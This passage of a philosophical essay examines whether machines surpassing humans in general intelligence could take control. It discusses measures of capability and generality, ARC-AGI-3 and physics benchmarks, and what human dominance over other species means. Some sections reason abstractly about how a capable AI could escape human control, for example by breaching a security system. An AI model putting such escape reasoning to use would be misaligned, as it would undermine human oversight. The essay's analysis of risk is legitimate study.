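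Another problem with the weaker meaning is that capability depends on how the tester numbers the levels of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the area changes if, for example, one switches to a logarithmic scale. Such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose someone relabels each difficulty h as √(10h). The scale still runs from 0 to 10, and no task or agent has changed, but A's capability rises from 5 to about 7.1 and C's from 7 to about 8.4. B's stays at 6, because B solves 60 percent of tasks at every level whatever the levels are called, so A now ranks above B. C stays ahead of A under any relabelling that keeps the tasks in the same order.

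Rankings can also depend on how reliable an agent has to be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, plots a model's success against the length of a task, meaning how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

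Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose one model has an h of 4 hours and a β of 1, and another has an h of 3 hours and a β of 2. The first model handles longer tasks at 50 percent reliability, but at 80 percent it manages tasks of only 1 hour, while the second manages 1.5 hours. The second model's curve is steeper, which in Hernández-Orallo's terms makes it more general.

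METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99 percent of the time. Measuring this would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. An agent with almost no gaps in its abilities differs most clearly from one with more gaps on these easy tasks.

Hernández-Orallo also considers what a machine would need in order to have no gaps up to a high level. Suppose the difficulty of a task is the length in bits of the shortest program that solves it. There are about 2<sup>h</sup> possible solutions of length h, so a machine that stored them all up to difficulty Ψ, with no parts in common, would need

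$$\sum_{h=0}^{\Psi} h\,2^h = (\Psi - 1)\,2^{\Psi+1} + 2 \ \text{ bits}$$

This is about 5 megabytes for a capability of 20, 11 terabytes for 40, and 17 exabytes (17 million terabytes) for 60. A machine that learned its solutions could be far smaller, but it would need data or time. If difficulty also includes a solution's running time, a simple search needs roughly 2<sup>h</sup> steps for a task of difficulty h, or about a million steps at difficulty 20 and a trillion at 40.

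This gives step 6 some support, as does the impossible size of Block's table of replies. But the figures are too high, because real programs share many parts. They also do not apply to a machine that stores solutions only to the tasks that determine who is in control.

### People, animals and programs

Capability and generality can be nearly unrelated in practice as well as in invented examples. One study applied the measures to 496 people who attempted 23 mazes, each requiring a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. Generality, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, was 0 for someone who did equally well at every level of difficulty. The average was 0.31. Sixty-six people scored below 0, meaning they tended to do worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so people's capability at the mazes gave practically no indication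 of how many gaps they had.

In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters, such as a, c, e, g. The researchers calculated the difficulty of each series from the length and running time of the shortest program that could produce its pattern. Among the people, capability and generality correlated at 0.36, so more capable people tended to have fewer gaps.

Two of the programs could handle only series whose letters advance by regular steps. They solved some hard series of that kind but failed simple series that followed other rules, so they reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but had less generality than most of the people. They resemble B in the worked example. MagicHaskeller, a program that infers rules from examples and was not built for letter series, came near the middle of the human range on both measures.

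Ten rats had to distinguish a new odour from those they had already smelled, which eventually numbered about 70. Their performance curve was even flatter. Most did only slightly worse as the number of odours grew, so there was no clear point at which their memory was full. The number of odours was a poor predictor of whether a rat would succeed on a given trial.

All these results concern generality within one kind of task. A pocket calculator might be fully general at arithmetic, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, acknowledge that their measure does not capture success over "wildly different areas of problem-space". To compare general intelligence, a tester would have to draw tasks from many domains and rate their difficulty on a common scale, for instance by deciding which maze is as hard as a given crossword.

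### Whether there is a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that every such decision is arbitrary. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and there is no definitive way to sort them. Suppose someone divides all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to "Model X". Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that some "Model Y" will always be about as plausible and give a very different result.

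Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like LeCun, stress how specialised humans are, and they reject the human mind as a natural standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling. A single underlying capacity that explained performance on every task could help settle how much weight each ability should get, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. For example, making out the shapes in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and they see no clear reason to class it with solving word puzzles.

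Mathematical results support them on the weights. *Universal Intelligence* concedes that the ranking of agents can change with the reference computer that sets the weights, although natural choices made little difference for simple agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the weights can be chosen to bring the score of any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

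Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent is at least as good as another in every computable environment and better in some. Whenever two agents would act differently in some situation, one can construct an environment that leads both to that situation and from then on rewards only one of them. By this standard a superintelligence is not superior to a goldfish, because some environment rewards only what the goldfish does. Superiority therefore has to be defined over a limited set of environments. This restriction matters little to the argument about dominance, since humans and machines would compete in the same one.

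Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares the intelligence of two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. The election rule must respect unanimous votes and rank any two agents using only the votes on those two. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that, with finitely many environments, every such rule is a dictatorship, in which a single environment always decides. With infinitely many environments, other rules exist, but they depend on mathematical objects that nobody can construct explicitly.

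Any real test has finitely many tasks, so Arrow's theorem limits how we can rank minds if each task counts as a vote that records only which mind did better. A tester usually also knows by how much. A weighted average uses that information, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but this brings back the problem of choosing weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but many comparisons give the same result under all reasonable weights. They accept this for chess machines, which they consider narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They establish only that some pairs of minds have no definite ranking.

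A study by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues shows both possibilities. They replace the single scale of difficulty with 18, for abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds, and draw a separate curve for each. They tested 15 language models, the newest from around the start of 2025, on 16,108 questions. The profiles of several models crossed. Very large models had the most knowledge, while some much smaller models trained to reason step by step did well at logic. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, reports that newer models generally did better than older ones, "but not consistently across all abilities".

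With such profiles, strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities. It will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second score is too low and its high third score doesn't help. A system that scores higher than another on every scale is clearly superior, but if each leads on some scales, which one is superior depends on what we want them to do.

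Their results also suggest that intelligence has fewer important dimensions than Chilson and Schwitzgebel imply when they call it "massively multidimensional." According to Microsoft, the profiles predicted success on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. All the questions were in text, so the finding does not extend to skills such as grasping objects or navigating a building.

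### Better at two thousand things

Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page of their online supplement. They imagine a brother who composes better classical music than his sister, while she writes better novels. Neither is obviously smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she at two thousand, it becomes "a little silly" to insist that they are equals. They add that nobody has to assign exact levels of intelligence to ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies. It is enough that AIs are improving at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance.

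Counting skills proves little, because the total depends on how one divides them up. The brother could list fugues, minuets and several thousand other forms of composition separately and claim to be ahead. It is better to weight skills by practical importance. If the question is about control, engineering counts for more than minuets, so the weights are much less arbitrary than they would be for intelligence in the abstract. "More intelligent" therefore has a usable meaning once the purpose of the comparison is fixed.

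However, this defence of steps 4 and 5 does not support step 6. An AI that had learned each skill separately and could learn nothing new would still outperform humans on all two thousand. To defend step 6, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to add that only a machine with general intelligence could outperform humans on every skill, or that the contest would involve problems outside the list.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever be superior in every respect, because humans will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would make, and consider it much likelier than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. They call such machines "savant systems", a term from the philosopher Susan Schneider. They also warn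 against reading too much into a machine's odd mistakes. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but humans have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

Their prediction may be correct, but it offers limited reassurance that humans would stay in control, since humans came to dominate other animals without being better at every task. People's remaining advantages would protect them only if those advantages included something machines needed or could not defend against.

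### Generality and predictability

Greater generality can also make a machine easier to manage, because people who know how difficult a task is can predict more accurately whether a general system will succeed at it. The owner of a fully general household assistant, for example, could rely on it for every easy job. Burden and Hernández-Orallo still accept that generality tends to increase risk, because a system that is good at a wide range of tasks takes longer to check for safety.

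The paper illustrates the difference between generality and capability with a simple grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a pit. The difficulty of a layout depends on how often an agent that moves at random would fail. One agent reaches the goal whenever the goal is nearby, which makes it general but not very capable. Another, trained mostly on goals in the upper half of the grid, reaches only goals there. It may cross the whole grid to reach one goal but miss another two squares away because that goal is in the lower half. The paper uses this world to define its measures and does not report an experiment comparing how dangerous the agents are.

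High capability also makes a machine harder to predict. If a machine is better than people at some task, they may be confident that it will succeed without knowing how, because if they could predict exactly what it would do, they would be as good at the task as the machine. A chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without being able to predict its next move.

For a fixed capability, a more general machine succeeds at fewer very hard tasks. Suppose a machine can escape human control only by breaking through a security system, which is a task of difficulty 8. A fully general machine with a capability of 6 would fail. Machine B also has a capability of 6, but it succeeds at 60 percent of tasks of difficulty 8. B would be the more dangerous of the two, even though it is much less general and often fails at trivial tasks.

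One question in *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, which describes a research project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is which trade-offs are safe between general systems of limited capability and more capable systems that are less general. The trade-off exists only if developers hold capability down. If they filled B's gaps and left its successes alone, B would solve everything up to difficulty 10. Its capability would rise from 6 to 10, and people could predict with certainty that it would get through the security system.

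## Whether present AI systems have general intelligence or only breadth

The best evidence on step 4, the claim that machines can come to exceed humans in general intelligence, comes from the AI systems developers have already built. The leading AI models of late 2026 write software, translate, play games and prove theorems, so hardly anyone disputes their breadth, but people disagree about where it comes from. Developers train the models on much of what people have written and then on huge numbers of practice tasks. A model trained this way could become very broad by learning each task separately, the way Alice memorised each of her 2,450 routes.

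Giving a model unfamiliar tasks should show whether it has general intelligence or only breadth, but outsiders rarely know what a model has practised. Researchers have instead examined whether models' skills improve together, how quickly models master games whose rules they aren't told, whether they discover anything new, and where they still fail.

### One factor in the benchmark scores

If a model's many skills all depended on a single ability, models with more of it would do better at nearly everything. Benchmark scores follow this pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

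The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces such scores to one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind it, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. A model of capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D of

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a model two units higher should score 88 percent. One number per model would predict scores badly if the skills were unrelated. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which describes an index built from 39 benchmarks, the predictions match the real scores very well.

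The same article applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the rest as possible. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. Human test scores show a similar pattern, with the first component typically accounting for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. Psychologists call the ability they infer from this pattern g, for general intelligence.

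The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics. The analyst could not interpret it until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest. The remaining components were consistent with noise.

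The analysis describes differences between models. Scores on different skills can be correlated across models even when nothing inside any model connects those skills, so the analysis does not establish that the models have something like g. Suppose a company releases one model a year, each made of separate programs for chess, translation and tax law. It spends twice as much on each program in the second year as in the first, and three times as much in the third. All three scores rise together with the budget, and a single component reflecting that budget captures practically all the variance, although the programs share no parts.

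Real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI warns that comparisons over long periods inflate the correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Many models also lack scores on some benchmarks. For the component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which probably strengthened the common pattern. Factor analysis can also miss a general ability if every model has the same amount of it, because the ability would then cause no differences between them.

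Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor.

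### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, part of the puzzle series that Chollet began, is close to such a benchmark. It consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1 percent.

The general factor did not at first carry over to ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, lists GPT-5.6 (July 2026) in its *Results* at 92.5 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to memory, because the official test software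 discarded the model's reasoning between moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and let the model condense long histories, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the provider adapter, for about $19,000. Later models show the same pattern. The standard-harness scores for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

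| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

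The number of actions roughly corresponds to E, the experience term in Chollet's formula, so this measures learning as well as skill. Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out how each game operated, which is much more like Beth's map than Alice's routes. It invented a shorthand for objects, positions and rules, in which one plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

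Several things limit the comparison with people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline was the second-best human on each level, but ARC Prize dropped it because one lucky early choice could determine it. The median player is easier to beat. Chollet's formula also counts priors, and Astra had far more practice at programming and puzzles than most of the public, though the people had a lifetime of experience too. The human players were cheap by comparison. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, and it estimates that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

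The gap between the two harnesses' scores has two plausible explanations. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that ordinary people need no special help with these games, so an AGI shouldn't either, which would make the lower score, 62.7 percent, the fairer one. But people do not forget their reasoning after every move, and a test that made them do so would underrate them. The higher score therefore seems to be a better measure of what the model can learn, while the lower score shows how much it depends on software that preserves its memory.

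Smaller systems show that a model can learn a game without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents on an openly available language model and ran them without internet access. Each agent tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The best submissions scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics processor for nine hours, and 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder found that the result came from many choices of design and training rather than any single component, so some of the credit belongs to the developer, as Chollet would insist.

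Vinyals's complaint that Google's models cannot learn from experience only partly applies to these agents. They learn within a game, but what they learn is stored only in their notes. A person who has played fifty such games approaches the next one differently without rereading anything.

A high ARC score does not by itself prove general intelligence, because a small system built for one kind of puzzle can evidently get a respectable score. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Frieder's starting model had about 2,300 times as many parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Astra is more impressive because the same model that solves these puzzles also does physics and writes software.

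ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It notes that the games in its test are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Chollet argued that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, but it does not follow that any system that solves ARC-AGI-3 is an AGI. ARC Prize plans to launch a successor that will require new ideas in early 2027.

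### Results that nobody had

In 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Neither proof existed for a model to look up, so these results rule out the simplest version of the repertoire view, which holds that models only repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written.

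AlphaZero found chess strategies that no human had taught it, but it remained a narrow system. Mathematics resembles chess in that a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work. Faisal reports the ARC Prize team's view that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. Such success shows great power in one domain, but evidence of generality has to come from what the same models do in other domains.

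*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of about $2.30, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

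The problems are what physicists call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. One asks how long a certain black hole takes to reach a turning point in its evaporation. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four, so the solver has to find the paper, rework its equations and solve the new ones numerically. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3, two weaker models, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is how a system that relies on a repertoire of methods fails when a detail changes. Astra made the adjustment. Models that all have great breadth can therefore differ in whether they can adapt a method they have.

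Chandra and colleagues also found evidence of a vast repertoire. Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. The models had apparently memorised much of theoretical physics. Astra's success combines stored knowledge with the ability to rework it, as an expert's does. However, each model attempted the set only once under each condition, and some specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems, which may have leaked the answers.

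### Where the models still fail

The same models do far worse when they have to run a whole research project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists created from their own past research. An agent receives roughly what a supervisor would tell a new member of the group. It must review the literature, choose a method, do the work within ten hours and write a paper. An attempt passes only if its numbers satisfy an automatic check and the research meets every requirement that the physicist considers essential. Each model tried every task three times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27.4 percent). GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 percent at its highest setting.

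Physicists then read all 168 attempts Astra made at a slightly lower setting. Of the 143 attempts marked as failures, 48 percent involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough, 34 percent a lack of expert intuition, and 27 percent poor use of the literature, with some attempts counted under more than one heading. The failures seldom came from ignorance of physics or wrong calculations. In one typical lapse, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption. In others, it kept adjusting the wrong part of a calculation because it had not recognised the main source of error. The review also found nine attempts that had been unfairly marked as failures, and correcting them raised Astra's pass rate at that setting from 14.9 to 20.2 percent.

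Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from their own work with agents, though they could not quantify it. They think current agents are bad at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is still interesting, as a good physicist does. When they asked agents to propose new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a human might find dull.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The two physics tests fit this description, but they also differ in task length. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* take an expert about a day, while the projects behind *FrontierPhysics* took their authors about 270 days on average. Models fail more often on longer tasks of any kind.

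Opus solved 92 percent of the short problems. On the long projects, its numbers passed the automatic check 45.8 percent of the time, and it passed the check and met all the other requirements 27.4 percent of the time. So most of the drop occurred on results that a computer could verify. The models seem to do worse on the long projects more because they must choose the method themselves and stay on course than because someone must judge the result. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

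*FrontierPhysics* also lacks a fair human comparison. The physicists' own papers earned 96.2 percent of the available marks on the criteria that apply to a manuscript, but those papers took months. Nobody gave a physicist from outside the field ten hours and a one-page brief. Such a physicist might well fail more often than Opus did.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure such unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divide human cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, based on a leading theory in psychology. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories. The separate scores are more informative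 than the total, because a system with middling scores in every ability could also total 57.

A zero for long-term memory is a serious gap for a general intelligence, because a system that retains nothing has to learn everything again. Developers often work around it by giving models notes, searchable records or very long inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds mask the deficit. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 a year later partly support this view, since its score fell by more than a third without software to preserve its reasoning. But people also rely on notebooks and libraries, and if an AI competitor's notes work well enough, its rivals have little reason to care that its memory is stored outside the model.

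### Whether human-level general intelligence has arrived

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that it does. They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every domain or a humanlike design. Since no human is perfect or an expert in everything, they think it would be unfair to demand more of a machine. The results of late 2026 are considerably stronger than those they had when they wrote. A model now learns unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person and solves research problems across more of physics than any one physicist could.

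Goldfeder and colleagues reject the conclusion, objecting that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposed test, in which a machine enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Humans adapt well to places they have never seen. But the test requires physical ability as well as reasoning about an unfamiliar place. A paralysed physicist could not make the coffee either, so failing to lift the pot would be weaker evidence that a machine lacks intelligence than failing to work out where a stranger might keep the cups. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this reasoning about unfamiliar places, in a much simpler world.

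Another doubt concerns how the models succeed. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written in mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. They thought it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, while a child performs comparable tasks with "deeper mental gears". They left open whether more scale would close the gap or whether some component was missing. Astra's performance on new games makes the comparison with a child hard to maintain in that domain. The circular checking in *FrontierPhysics* does look like the work of a system that has learned the form of verification better than its purpose. But human researchers make the same mistake, and we cannot tell from the failures alone whether a component is missing.

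Yudkowsky and Soares add that the answer depends on what one means by general intelligence, and this still seems right. If it means the ability to learn some things that neither a system nor its developers had encountered, the leading models have it, but they do not yet meet ARC Prize's stricter standard. Step 4 is about what machines could become able to do, and the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 from below 1 percent in March 2026 to 99.9 percent in September makes it hard to name a level of learning ability that machines could not reach.

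In the contingent world, the rise would have happened only because developers found the right training and software for one more kind of task, and they would have to do so again for the next. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to continuing this way, but each gain would require further investment.

Which tasks models lag on also matters, because people gain and keep control largely through long projects in which nobody supplies the method, such as building a company, winning an election or fighting a war. If physics is representative, models are weakest at this kind of work. A model could therefore learn new games faster than most people and still have less of the general intelligence needed to compete for control.

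## What human dominance is and what explains it

Whether machines would need general intelligence to compete for control depends partly on how humans gained control. Step 1 of the argument is that humans dominate other species, and step 2 is that they do so because of superior general intelligence. Step 1 needs testing because people use "dominant" in at least five senses. A dominant species might have the greatest total weight, change the environment most, win conflicts over land, determine what happens to other species, or last a long time. Humans do well by some of these standards and badly by others.

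### Weight and ecological impact

Humans make up only about a ten-thousandth of the living matter on Earth. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated the mass of each major group of organisms by the carbon it contains.

| Group | Billions of tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
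| Termites | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Biomass is a poor measure of dominance. Bacteria have more than a thousand times the biomass of humans, though the estimate for bacteria could be off by a factor of ten, and about 90 percent of their mass lies deep underground, where they grow extremely slowly. Termites and a single species of Antarctic krill each have nearly as much biomass as humans.

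Humans look much more dominant when compared only with other mammals. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, put the live weight of humans at about 390 million tonnes and that of livestock at 630 million. Wild mammals weighed 40 million tonnes in the sea and 20 million on land, or about 6 percent of the combined weight of humans, livestock and wild mammals. Other ecologists, using local population densities, estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species of wild land mammal. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that about 85 percent of that figure comes from ten species and that the method gives unreasonably large populations. Even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, wild mammals would still make up less than 9 percent of the total.

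Most of this imbalance is recent. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute, where much of this research was done, reports that wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domesticated mammals have risen to 1,100 million. Figures for the time before humans had much effect are far less certain. Bar-On and colleagues used a 2008 estimate for that period, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the media and campaigners have largely ignored its uncertainty.

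Even among mammals, a species' total weight is a poor guide to how much control it has. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts cattle at 38 percent of mammal biomass and humans at 36 percent. But farmers decide how many cattle there are and when most of them die, so the great weight of cattle is evidence of human dominance.

Ecological impact has a similar weakness. Humans have an enormous effect on the environment. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since before civilisation. Milo and colleagues (2025) compared how much living mass different animals move around, and found that human movement is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. But as Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cyanobacteria put the oxygen into Earth's atmosphere,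 and all animals that breathe it depend on them. They did this without having brains or choosing anything. The argument about machines concerns whose choices count, so it needs a different sense of dominance.

### The fate of gorillas, rats and bacteria

AI Impacts describes human dominance as a tendency to win conflicts with other animals over the use of land. This is closer to the argument's own definition, which requires one-sided control over the other party's fate. But a species can lose its land and flourish somewhere else. Ants lose their nest when a builder pours concrete over it, though builders pose little threat to ants in general.

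Mountain gorillas meet this definition even when they are doing well. CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) reports that the Virunga mountains of central Africa held 242 of them in 1981 and 604 at a later census. Virunga National Park's *Recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population* adds 459 in the only other habitat, around Bwindi in Uganda, for a world total of 1,063. Another census has recently finished, and its preliminary data show more growth, according to a Ugandan wildlife official cited in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

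People brought about this recovery, and mountain gorillas remain as subordinate to humans as they were before it. Rangers guard the parks, vets treat the gorillas, and nearby communities receive a share of what tourists pay to see them. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) warns that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection. The gorillas also cannot enlarge their forest as their numbers grow. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) describes residents planting trees outside Bwindi so that they have less reason to cut the ones inside.

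Grauer's gorillas, the other subspecies of eastern gorilla, have fared worse. Senckenberg reports that their numbers have dropped by about 60 percent in roughly 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, in a region with mining, spreading farms and armed conflict. Their fate depended on choices people made about minerals, food and war, usually without thinking of gorillas, and no government decided to get rid of them. One group can therefore dominate another without having a policy towards it, or even a single decision-maker.

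Rats are harder to classify than gorillas. People have cleared them from islands such as South Georgia but never from a large city, and rats thrive on human grain and in sewers. Human choices affect where rats live and how many there are, though people could hardly exterminate them everywhere. Rats can spoil food and spread disease, but they don't determine humanity's future. The balance of power favours humans, though much less than it does with gorillas.

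Humans and bacteria strongly affect each other. Plague killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and humans could not digest food properly or grow most crops without bacteria. Antibiotics have given humans more control, but humans could not rid the world of bacteria and would not survive if they did. Humans therefore don't clearly dominate bacteria, though it would be odd to say that bacteria dominate humans, since bacteria make no choices. This makes step 1, the claim that humans dominate other species, too broad. It is true of large animals, which is enough for the gorilla comparison, but doubtful for microbes.

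### The emu campaign of 1932

People sometimes cite emus as large animals that beat humans. In late 1932, about 20,000 of them were eating and flattening wheat in Western Australia, much of it on marginal land that the government had given to veterans of the First World War. The army sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

The emus scattered when the soldiers fired. At an ambush beside a dam, the soldiers waited until about 1,000 emus had come close, but a gun jammed after they had killed about a dozen. They then mounted a gun on a truck, which couldn't keep up with the birds. Garner Gore (2016), in *Looking back*, estimates that they killed between 50 and 200 birds in the first week, using roughly 2,500 rounds. In a second attempt, they killed about 100 a week, using ten bullets for each emu, before the army recalled Meredith.

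According to Scientific American's *The Great Emu War*, civilians killed 57,034 emus in six months of 1934, more than fifty times the 986 confirmed kills that Meredith reported for the whole campaign. Scientific American attributes this to ammunition that the government supplied to local people, while Garner Gore credits a bounty on the birds. Either way, giving many people a reason and the means to hunt emus worked after machine guns had failed. Hunters killed about 284,700 more in the state between 1945 and 1960.

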